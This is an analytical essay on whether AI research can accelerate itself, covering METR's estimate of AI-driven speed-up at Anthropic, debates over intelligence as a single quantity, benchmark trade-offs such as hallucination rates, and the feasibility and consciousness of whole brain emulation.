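(return to research) × (research gain per point) × (points per unit of algorithmic gain) > 1.

One estimate of the return to research, which corresponds to r, divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Each has roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points, so gaining one point takes about a 15 per cent improvement. For the loop to sustain itself, a one-point gain has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive,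 so that the AI can find the next improvement at least as quickly.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The condition would hold if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

The estimated actual gain is about 9 per cent a point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI help in programming. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive.

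Staff may well have overestimated how much Claude helped them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true gain was smaller. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line was as useful as before. Others at METR dispute this conclusion. If output doubled over the same 16 points, it rose by about 4 per cent a point.

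The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table varies only that rate and keeps the growth of research effort at threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, for small models | 42% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold, from the *Rosetta Stone* index | 9% |
| 10-fold, from Epoch AI | 7% |

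The 9 per cent gain would already be about enough with the faster estimates, but would fall far short with the rate for small models. Faster growth in research effort would also raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. The comparison of 9 with 15 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

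An average over 16 points also may not show a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been about 19 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. They cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than people 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

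Even a loop that passes the threshold might accelerate only for a while, in what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If AI can improve only half of the computation in a training run, it can at most halve the total, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, because AI can try many changes and measure which ones work.

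### Anthropic's progress in 2026

In November 2026, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

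METR compared growth in Anthropic's version of the capability index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. The scores may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its newer models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

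METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, or, on a simple reading, about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was very unsure of this share and thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid revealing information that could speed up other developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be especially useful for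 judging what AI could do without more chips.

Anthropic's hardware was not fixed during this period. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But training compute could still have grown at its old rate, and experiments use chips other than those used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year.

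Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the extra chips for research probably mattered a great deal. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose AI made labour 1.9 times as productive and Anthropic increased its research compute to 1.9 times what it would otherwise have been. Progress would then be 1.9 times as fast, but AI's direct contribution would be only 55 per cent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80 per cent covers both the AI help and the extra compute, AI's direct share of the whole acceleration falls to 44 per cent. Without the extra compute, the same AI help would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast. With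 fixed hardware, progress would have been slower still, because Anthropic would also have lost the ordinary growth in compute.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, so the 44 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement. METR's findings are good evidence that AI now helps to improve AI software, but they don't show that the improvement would continue on fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could test this directly by randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute each research team gets. A cheaper version would use AI researchers in place of people. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress their company would make if it doubled either its researchers or its chips and kept the other the same.

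## Whether intelligence can be turned up like a single quantity

In the equations for self-improvement, a mind's capability is a single number that better software raises. A simpler argument, which makes the same assumption, is that people can adjust a digital mind's intelligence because they can rewrite its software. This argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A digital mind's intelligence depends on its algorithms, data structures and parameters, as well as on its hardware.
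2. The mind's owner can change all of that software while the hardware stays the same.
3. Some of the possible changes would make the mind more intelligent.
4. The owner can find those changes and control the size of their effect.
5. So the mind's intelligence is tunable.

Premises 1 and 2 are true almost by definition, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. An editor can change any letter in a novel, yet most such changes are misprints, and no setting makes a novel 10 per cent better. The argument therefore needs premises 3 and 4, and how much evidence they need depends on what "tunable" means. It could mean that intelligence is any of the following:

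- **Improvable:** some change to the software would raise it, whether or not anyone knows which.
- **Predictable:** people can choose a change and know beforehand roughly how much it will help.
- **Separable:** people can raise intelligence and leave the mind's other traits, such as its honesty or its goals, as they were.

Intelligence may not be a single quantity like the volume of a radio. Turning the volume knob makes the sound louder, by an amount the listener can guess, without changing the station. But if one of a mind's abilities improves and another gets worse, it isn't clear whether the mind has become more intelligent.

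### One number for every environment

Psychologists have disagreed for a century about whether intelligence is a single quantity. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and called the common factor g, for general intelligence. Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities instead, and J. P. Guilford's theory eventually had 150. A popular compromise puts g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

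In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed this dispute and looked for what the rival definitions had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that phrase into a formula.

An environment, in their sense, is any set of rules that a computer could follow. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. A more intelligent player also keeps count of the results and changes the guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

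An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is its expected reward V in each environment, multiplied by a weight and added up over all environments:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. (Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in any environment at 1, which keeps the sum finite.)

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next number, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

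By Legg and Hutter's measure, Deep Blue was very unintelligent. It excelled only at chess, a fairly complicated environment to which the measure gives a tiny weight, and was useless in all others. If the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a strong player, but Deep Blue's engineers would have had to reprogram it. Legg and Hutter rank it below a trivial program that records which actions were rewarded after which observations and usually repeats them.

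The formula defines intelligence as a single quantity, but that quantity can't be calculated exactly because no program can calculate K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) works on a computable substitute and acknowledges that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent earns 0.8 in a simple environment and 0.2 in a complicated one, while another earns 0.6 and 0.7. The first agent scores higher overall (0.74 to 0.61) if the simple environment gets nine tenths of the weight, but lower (0.50 to 0.65) if the weights are equal.

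Anyone can average any list of abilities into one number. Whether that number measures something people could turn up depends on whether the abilities rise and fall together.

### Whether test scores follow one scale

In AI models, different abilities mostly improve together. The capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* represents each model with a single number. A fitting program starts with all capabilities and benchmark difficulties at zero, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

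On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explain 71 per cent of the variation on average. On those with more than 40, they explain 81 per cent. The capability number also predicts a result that played no part in the fitting, METR's estimate of how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model starts failing too often. The fitted relation is

minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

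where C is capability. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, and explains 85 per cent of the variation in METR's figures (on a logarithmic scale). A test of PhD-level science questions, used alone, explains 75 per cent.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the researchers set the difficulty of one easy benchmark to zero. GPT-5's score of 2.65 therefore doesn't mean it is 66 per cent more capable than GPT-4, which scored 1.60, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. Speed is easier to multiply. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, but that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten.

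A good fit also doesn't show that there is one thing inside the models to adjust. If a school tested children aged five to fifteen in reading, arithmetic and running, one number per child would predict all three results quite well, because older children do better at all of them. But running practice wouldn't improve anyone's arithmetic. The models behind the *Rosetta Stone* scale span several years in which developers increased compute and data while also improving their methods, so the models' abilities could have risen together for a similar reason.

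Overlap between tests can also produce a common factor, and this is as true of g in people as it is of AI. If two tests each depend on ten unrelated skills of equal importance and share five of them, their scores will correlate at 0.5. Practising a shared skill would help a little with both tests, but there would be no general ability to practise.

*Rosetta Stone* uses a single number for each model's capability for simplicity, but concedes that one number doesn't cleanly capture what a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The paper takes this as weak evidence that the two companies had optimised for different things.

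### Apes, humans and the size of brains

Evolution is the most dramatic evidence that biological intelligence can be improved. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that fairly minor changes in brain volume and wiring can have major consequences, citing the difference between what humans and other apes have achieved. He expected the far larger changes possible in machines to matter even more.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, but Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that most of the difference between the species is "almost certainly algorithmic". He reasons that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging the brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, into a modern person, evolution would probably have done it much sooner.

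Yudkowsky then uses the growth of the brain as evidence about its algorithms. Suppose a mutation lets a brain that takes 20 per cent of the body's energy do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, evolution would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. When lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it than before.

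The inference from brain growth to better algorithms is clever but not secure. Brains would also have grown with the same algorithms if food became easier to get, or if competition with other people made thinking more valuable. Yudkowsky admits that the record is very weak evidence of how much a given increase in brain size would raise intelligence. Human achievements are also a poor measure of individual intelligence, because there are many more humans than chimpanzees and humans build on what earlier generations learned.

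The comparison does show that changes to an ape's brain can produce a far more capable one, and that the hardware needed is modest, since brain size rose only fourfold. But nobody chose the changes, and they took millions of years. If Yudkowsky is right about the algorithms, the benefit of each extra neuron also depends on how the rest of the brain works, so a designer couldn't assume a fixed gain per neuron.

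Among living people, those with larger brains also tend to score slightly higher on IQ tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of brain volume and IQ, with more than 26,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.24. Many other defensible ways of selecting and analysing the studies mostly gave figures in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37. The first brain-scan study had reported 0.51, and estimates have tended to shrink since.

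A correlation of 0.24 means brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ. Someone whose brain is larger than about five sixths of other people's would, on average, score 3 or 4 points above the mean. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a similar correlation, 0.276, from a single British sample of 18,426 people. It adds that men's and women's brains differ substantially in size, but their average intelligence differs little or not at all, probably because other features of the brain compensate.

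Part of the link between brain size and intelligence may be causal. Some researchers test this by using genetic variants as a natural experiment, since people inherit them more or less at random. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* uses this method and estimates that the volume inside the skull has an effect of 0.22 on cognitive ability, close to the ordinary correlation. It also finds signs that cognitive ability influences brain structure. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to regions of the cortex in 11,289 people and finds the strongest link with the surface area of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain.

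An experimenter with an emulation might therefore try enlarging that region first. But these studies compare people who grew up with the brains they have, so they can't show what would happen if an adult brain suddenly gained 10 per cent more neurons whose connections hadn't been shaped by experience.

### No free lunch

A mathematical result seems to rule out turning up general intelligence. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. The following year he and William Macready published similar "no free lunch" theorems for search.

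A small example shows why the learning theorem holds. A program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. There are eight possible strings, two for each opening pair, so 000 and 001 both begin with 00. Every rule is therefore right for exactly four of the eight strings, and rules differ only in which four. This is true of repeating the last digit, switching it or always predicting 0, and of any cleverer rule.

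According to the theorem, all search methods that never check a place twice find the best value equally quickly, on average over every possible assignment of values to a set of places. This is consistent with the earlier name search, where halving works because the list is alphabetical. Averaged over all possible orders of the list, halving would have no advantage.

These averages treat every string, or every assignment of values, as equally likely. Almost all of those possibilities are noise. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits. The real world is much more orderly, since objects tend to stay where they were and tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's. If 000 and 111 each turn up 40 per cent of the time, and the other six three-digit binary strings share the remaining 20 per cent, then predicting that the next digit will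 match the last one is right 87 per cent of the time, while predicting that it will differ is right only 13 per cent of the time.

So one mind can be better than another at nearly everything that comes up. The theorems still require it to do worse somewhere, but that can be in worlds made of noise, where nobody needs it to do well. The theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure because it gives simple environments more weight. They do show that without some such assumption, all agents would tie.

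### Abilities that move separately

Real trade-offs and mismatches are a more serious problem for the idea that intelligence can be turned up like a single quantity, and the AI models of late 2026 have many of them.

One example is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and allows them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

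The firm's overall score on this test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so we can estimate how three of the models handled 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers and Argon the fewest, yet their overall scores are almost the same. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A quiz player would choose Opus 5.5, but someone checking drug doses might well prefer Argon.

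Broader scores can hide the same difference. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (September 2026) reports that Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. In October the firm added two benchmarks to the index and upgraded three others. Argon scores about 50 on the new version and GPT-6 Astra about 57. Changing the index was enough to turn the tie into a gap of about seven points, roughly the difference between some successive generations of models.

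An upgrade can improve some of a model's abilities without improving others. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra but no higher on a separate index of programming ability. Its hallucination rate rose from 50 to 59 per cent. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points overall but lost 3 in programming, mainly because it left out key facts when answering questions about code.

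A higher rate of guessing doesn't prove that a model has become less cautious, because as a model learns more, the questions it still gets wrong are a different and probably harder set. But Argon and GPT-6 Astra are far enough apart that the change in questions is unlikely to be the main explanation. Developers can apparently make a model more or less ready to guess, deliberately or by accident, at any level of ability.

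*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the model as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". The model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

A wider gap separates work that a program can check from work that it can't. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call this gap a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR found something similar when it added open-ended tasks to its own tests. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article about that work, reports that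 models had to design new evaluations of AI and that METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at rating philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning helps explain the gap, since it works best where a program can grade each attempt. Developers can raise a model's score in mathematics by training it on more problems with known answers, but they have no similar supply of correctly graded research ideas.

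Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check and is improving quickly at nearly all of them, although progress in research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be slower than average. If he is right, one scale could still describe the general direction of progress, with some abilities following a fixed distance behind.

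The rejected papers and useless evaluations show how good the models were at only one time, so they can't show whether the gap between capability scores and useful work is growing. That would take repeated measurements of both. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comes closer. He compared the task lengths inferred from capability scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their models actually do. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and he reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The companies' tasks may differ from METR's in more than messiness, so the exact ratios mean little, but a factor of 30 or 40 is too large to ignore when using a capability score to predict useful work.

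### What developers and emulation owners could adjust

AI models can be improved, and within limits the improvement is predictable. A company that trains a larger model by a familiar method can forecast its average performance fairly well, and so can a user who raises the effort setting, until the gains level off. Capability at the frontier has also risen steadily on the *Rosetta Stone* scale, but that steady rise comes from the combined results of a huge number of experiments, run on growing amounts of hardware. Developers can't predict which new method will work, and their forecasts for any one ability are less reliable than their forecasts of average performance.

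The evidence suggests that developers can't count on raising a model's intelligence without changing its other traits. Greater ability doesn't have to bring more guessing, since Google's models are highly capable and guess little. But each of these upgrades changed several traits at once, and developers had to test the finished model to find out which ones.

For emulations, the evidence supports only the claim that intelligence can be improved. Evolution, the differences among living people and the mice with better memories all make it likely that some change to a human brain would raise its abilities, but an experimenter could not use them to predict how much a particular edit would help. The mice are also evidence against separability, since the extra NR2B that improved their memory made them more sensitive to lasting pain.

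Side effects matter more for an emulation than for an AI model. A company can sell a more capable model with a different character under a new name, but an emulation is supposed to remain a particular person. An edit that raised its test scores but weakened its attachment to its family would defeat the purpose of emulation.

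## Whether a brain's program can be separated from its biology

Engineers can edit an emulation only if they can first copy a brain's program onto a computer. Some biologists and philosophers doubt that a brain has a program to copy.

Engineers design computers so that software is separate from hardware. Every processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of operations such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Any chip that can carry out those operations will run a program written for them, whatever its circuits look like. Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, describes the instruction set as the boundary between software and hardware. This boundary lets an engineer copy a program off a machine, change it and put it back without altering the machine.

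A brain has no boundary between software and hardware. Synapses pass on signals, and their strengths store what the brain has learned. Neurons also grow new branches, burn fuel and repair themselves, and all these activities affect one another. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), cites a study in which some of a neuron's spikes protected the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals. These spikes help maintain the cell, but other neurons receive them like any other signal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), writes that a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus, because use changes it. Engineers design computer chips to respond the same way each time.

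An emulation's program would be a description of the brain written by engineers, who could change it even if the brain has no separate program of its own. Forecasters can likewise change any number in a weather model, although the atmosphere doesn't run a program. This answers the objection that there is nothing separate to improve because the same structure in a brain computes, stores information, grows and metabolises. Separating the program from the biology depends on whether a description that leaves out some of the biology can still behave like the brain.

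### Scale separation

Emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that there is a level of description below which finer detail doesn't matter. Computers are designed to have such a level, since a program depends on whether a voltage counts as 0 or 1, not on its exact value. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* gives the example of a program that lets people play old Nintendo games on a PC. The program has to reproduce the console's operations on bits, but not its circuits. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and nobody can predict their large-scale flow without also simulating the small scale.

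Stimulating even a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed. An emulation that tracks single neurons would include that effect, but it would still drift away from the original brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore count an emulation as successful if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, so that it behaves as the same person might have done.

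The noise also helps answer the worry that brains are analogue and computers digital. Recordings of the electrical activity around neurons vary by a few millivolts, with background noise of tens of microvolts. The signal is therefore about a hundred times as large as the noise, so a 7-bit number, with 128 possible values, can record it about as finely as the noise allows.

Seth describes a test for scale separation. A level of description is informationally closed if finer detail wouldn't improve predictions of what happens at that level. Suppose a model includes every neuron's firing and every synapse's strength, and correctly predicts 90 per cent of the time whether a certain neuron will fire next. If adding the local concentration of dopamine raises this to 95 per cent, the first model was too coarse. If no further detail helps, the remaining 5 per cent is noise, which an emulation can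 imitate with random numbers.

If a model leaves out one biological detail, engineers can add it, so the omission doesn't show that emulation is impossible. Emulation would fail if they had to keep adding detail until nobody could scan or simulate it all. Seth thinks closure may be partly or wholly absent in living things, because natural selection didn't favor keeping the levels separate, as an engineer would.

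### What the model might have to include

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom guessed how likely an emulation was to need various kinds of biological detail, and how hard each would be to add.

| Feature | What it does | Needed? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Carry signals between neurons or change how neurons respond | Very likely | Minor |
| Volume transmission | Spreads chemical signals through the space around cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
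| Glia | Excite or inhibit nearby neurons, among other functions | Possible | Minor |
| Electrical fields | Let a neuron's current change how excitable its neighbours are | Possible | Medium |
| Quantum computation | Would process information in quantum states | Very unlikely | Profound |

Biologists then knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, which affect mood, learning and perception. Sandberg and Bostrom thought modelling all their interactions was probably crucial. The number of chemical signals left to discover is limited, because each usually needs a receptor and the genome contains a limited number of receptor genes. By one estimate, about 50 transmitters remained undiscovered.

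Volume transmission is harder to model because a wiring map doesn't show it. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from where a cell releases it. If a brain's 10^14 synapses were spread evenly, about 300,000 of them would lie within 0.1 millimetres of any point.

Glia send calcium signals to one another and to neurons, but these signals take seconds, much longer than a neuron takes to fire. Including glia in an emulation would require at least ten times as much storage but much less than ten times as much calculation. In later experiments, mice learned better after researchers gave them human glia. This is evidence that glia matter for learning, so calling their role only "possible" may have been too cautious.

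Electrical fields seemed to matter only in a few places, such as the olfactory system, because in most of the brain myelin (the insulation around nerve fibres) and the space between cells limit their effect. Some researchers had claimed a wider role for them in the hippocampus. Engineers could include them everywhere by dividing the simulated brain into about 1.4 trillion small compartments, which would take roughly 10 terabytes of memory.

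Gene expression, the process by which cells use genes to make proteins, has no rating of its own. It enters Sandberg and Bostrom's scale at level 7, which is more detailed than most participants in their workshop thought necessary. But experience can change the amount of a protein in the brain. For example, mice that played in a box of toys gained the protein NR2B and remembered better. An emulation with fixed amounts of each protein would miss such changes. But it might not have to simulate the genes if a simple rule could predict how experience changes each synapse.

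These ratings were informal guesses, and only working emulations can properly test them. The fruit fly model is an early test. It predicted responses to sweet tastes from little more than a wiring map, so much of the finer detail seems not to matter for a brief response to a taste. But the model can't learn, and slow chemical changes probably matter most for learning.

### Consciousness and capability

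Biological objections to digital minds are often objections to digital consciousness. Seth uses Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which is about what a system can do, whereas consciousness is about whether it feels like anything to be that system. Improving an emulation's memory makes the emulation more capable, whether or not it has experiences.

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with Chinese texts and a set of rules in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to the ones he receives, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer running the program would do, but still doesn't understand a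 word of Chinese.

Critics replied that the person is only part of a larger system, which includes the rules and the notes, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He concluded that a machine could understand only if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that no program could supply these powers by itself.

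Searle's argument implies no limit on a program's capability, because he assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If a programmer wrote better rules, the room would give better answers, but Searle still wouldn't understand them.

Godfrey-Smith's objection is also about experience, but it starts from what happens inside cells. Their large molecules are in constant random motion, and water molecules hit each one trillions of times a second. Cells work by nudging this motion in useful directions. In a brain, these processes are bound up with information processing. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a robot can really learn and perceive, in a coarse sense. But it lacks the fine-grained activity of living cells, so he sees no reason to think that it has experiences like ours. Rosenberg (2018) replied in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive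 processes?* that this account fails to explain subjective experience, largely because of the way metabolism is divided into modules.

Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and boundary, unlike a car factory, which makes cars rather than its own parts. Seth links consciousness to this self-maintenance through the way the brain predicts and regulates the body's state. A simulation of these processes might not be conscious, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

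Intelligence is different, because an accurate enough simulation of it may itself be intelligent. A computer that simulates a chess player does play chess. Seth allows that some biological forms of intelligence might be impossible to simulate, which would limit capability, but he is more tentative about this than about his doubts over consciousness.

Other researchers question whether life marks the right boundary. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary on Seth, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of living and engineered material and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems. It argues that convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of are very unlikely to be found.

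### Mortal computation

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022 that some computations can't be moved from the machine that learned them. As Kleiner explains, Hinton imagined hardware whose connections and components vary in unknown ways from one device to the next. A network that learns on one device relies on that device's peculiarities, so the learned parameters are useless on any other. Hinton called this mortal computation, because what the network has learned dies with the hardware. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can run on another machine.

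Suppose an analogue chip should turn an input of 1 into an output of 1, but one of its components passes on only 90 per cent of the signal. Learning sets a weight to 1.11, which cancels the fault. If that weight is copied to a second chip, whose component passes on 110 per cent, the output is 1.22. In a large network, many such errors could make the copied weights useless.

Something similar has happened with real chips. Seth describes experiments by Adrian Thompson, who used artificial evolution to configure programmable chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only at certain room temperatures, and Thompson tried to solve this by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. Other circuits depended on where their components were relative to the power supply.

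The main attraction of mortal computation is that it could save energy. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), hardware that calculates through its own physics could be faster, cheaper and more power-efficient than hardware that imitates the same process digitally. The drawback is that each network is tied to one device. Seth adds that digital computers use energy to constantly correct errors, so that every 1 stays a 1. Because brains use so little energy, he thinks any computation they do is probably mortal. *Mortal Computation* (2023) goes beyond efficiency and suggests that mortal computation may be necessary for artificial general intelligence, though the progress of ordinary AI software counts against this.

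Kleiner turns the idea into an argument about consciousness. Anything that runs a program must be able to carry out its basic instructions. Animals can't carry out a computer's instruction set. So if an animal is conscious and consciousness is a computation, that computation isn't a program.

Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't limit what programs can do. Kleiner distinguishes a computation, which is a particular process, from a mathematical function, which is only the relation between inputs and outputs. A mechanical adding machine and a laptop can add the same numbers by different processes. Similarly, a program might give every answer a brain would give without doing what the brain does. Kleiner also allows that ordinary computation might be able to produce consciousness.

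Mortal computation would prevent emulation only on the stronger of two readings that Kleiner describes. On the milder reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary one that depends on details nobody has measured. Somebody who measured the 90 per cent component could simulate the whole chip, and its learned weights would work in the simulation. A brain scan would likewise have to record the peculiarities of the brain's cells along with its synapse strengths. On the stronger reading, the hardware uses physical properties that no digital computation can reproduce exactly, though an approximation might still be good enough if its errors were smaller than the brain's noise.

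### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on how its parts interact, not on what they are made of. Chalmers (1995) defended this view of consciousness with a thought experiment in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every electrical and chemical input exactly as the neuron did. They then replace the other neurons one by one, along with the glia if those matter, until the whole brain is silicon. The person's behaviour never changes, because every replacement does the same job as the original.

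If the silicon brain isn't conscious, consciousness must have disappeared as the neurons were replaced. It might have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron could end a person's entire experience, which Chalmers finds hardly believable. Or it might have faded. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red, because his behaviour hasn't changed, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He is still conscious and thinking clearly, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this implausible too and concludes that the silicon brain is probably as conscious as the original, though he calls this an argument from plausibility, not a proof.

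Seth mentions the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument is circular. If consciousness does depend on biology, it would change during the replacement, and the person might not notice.

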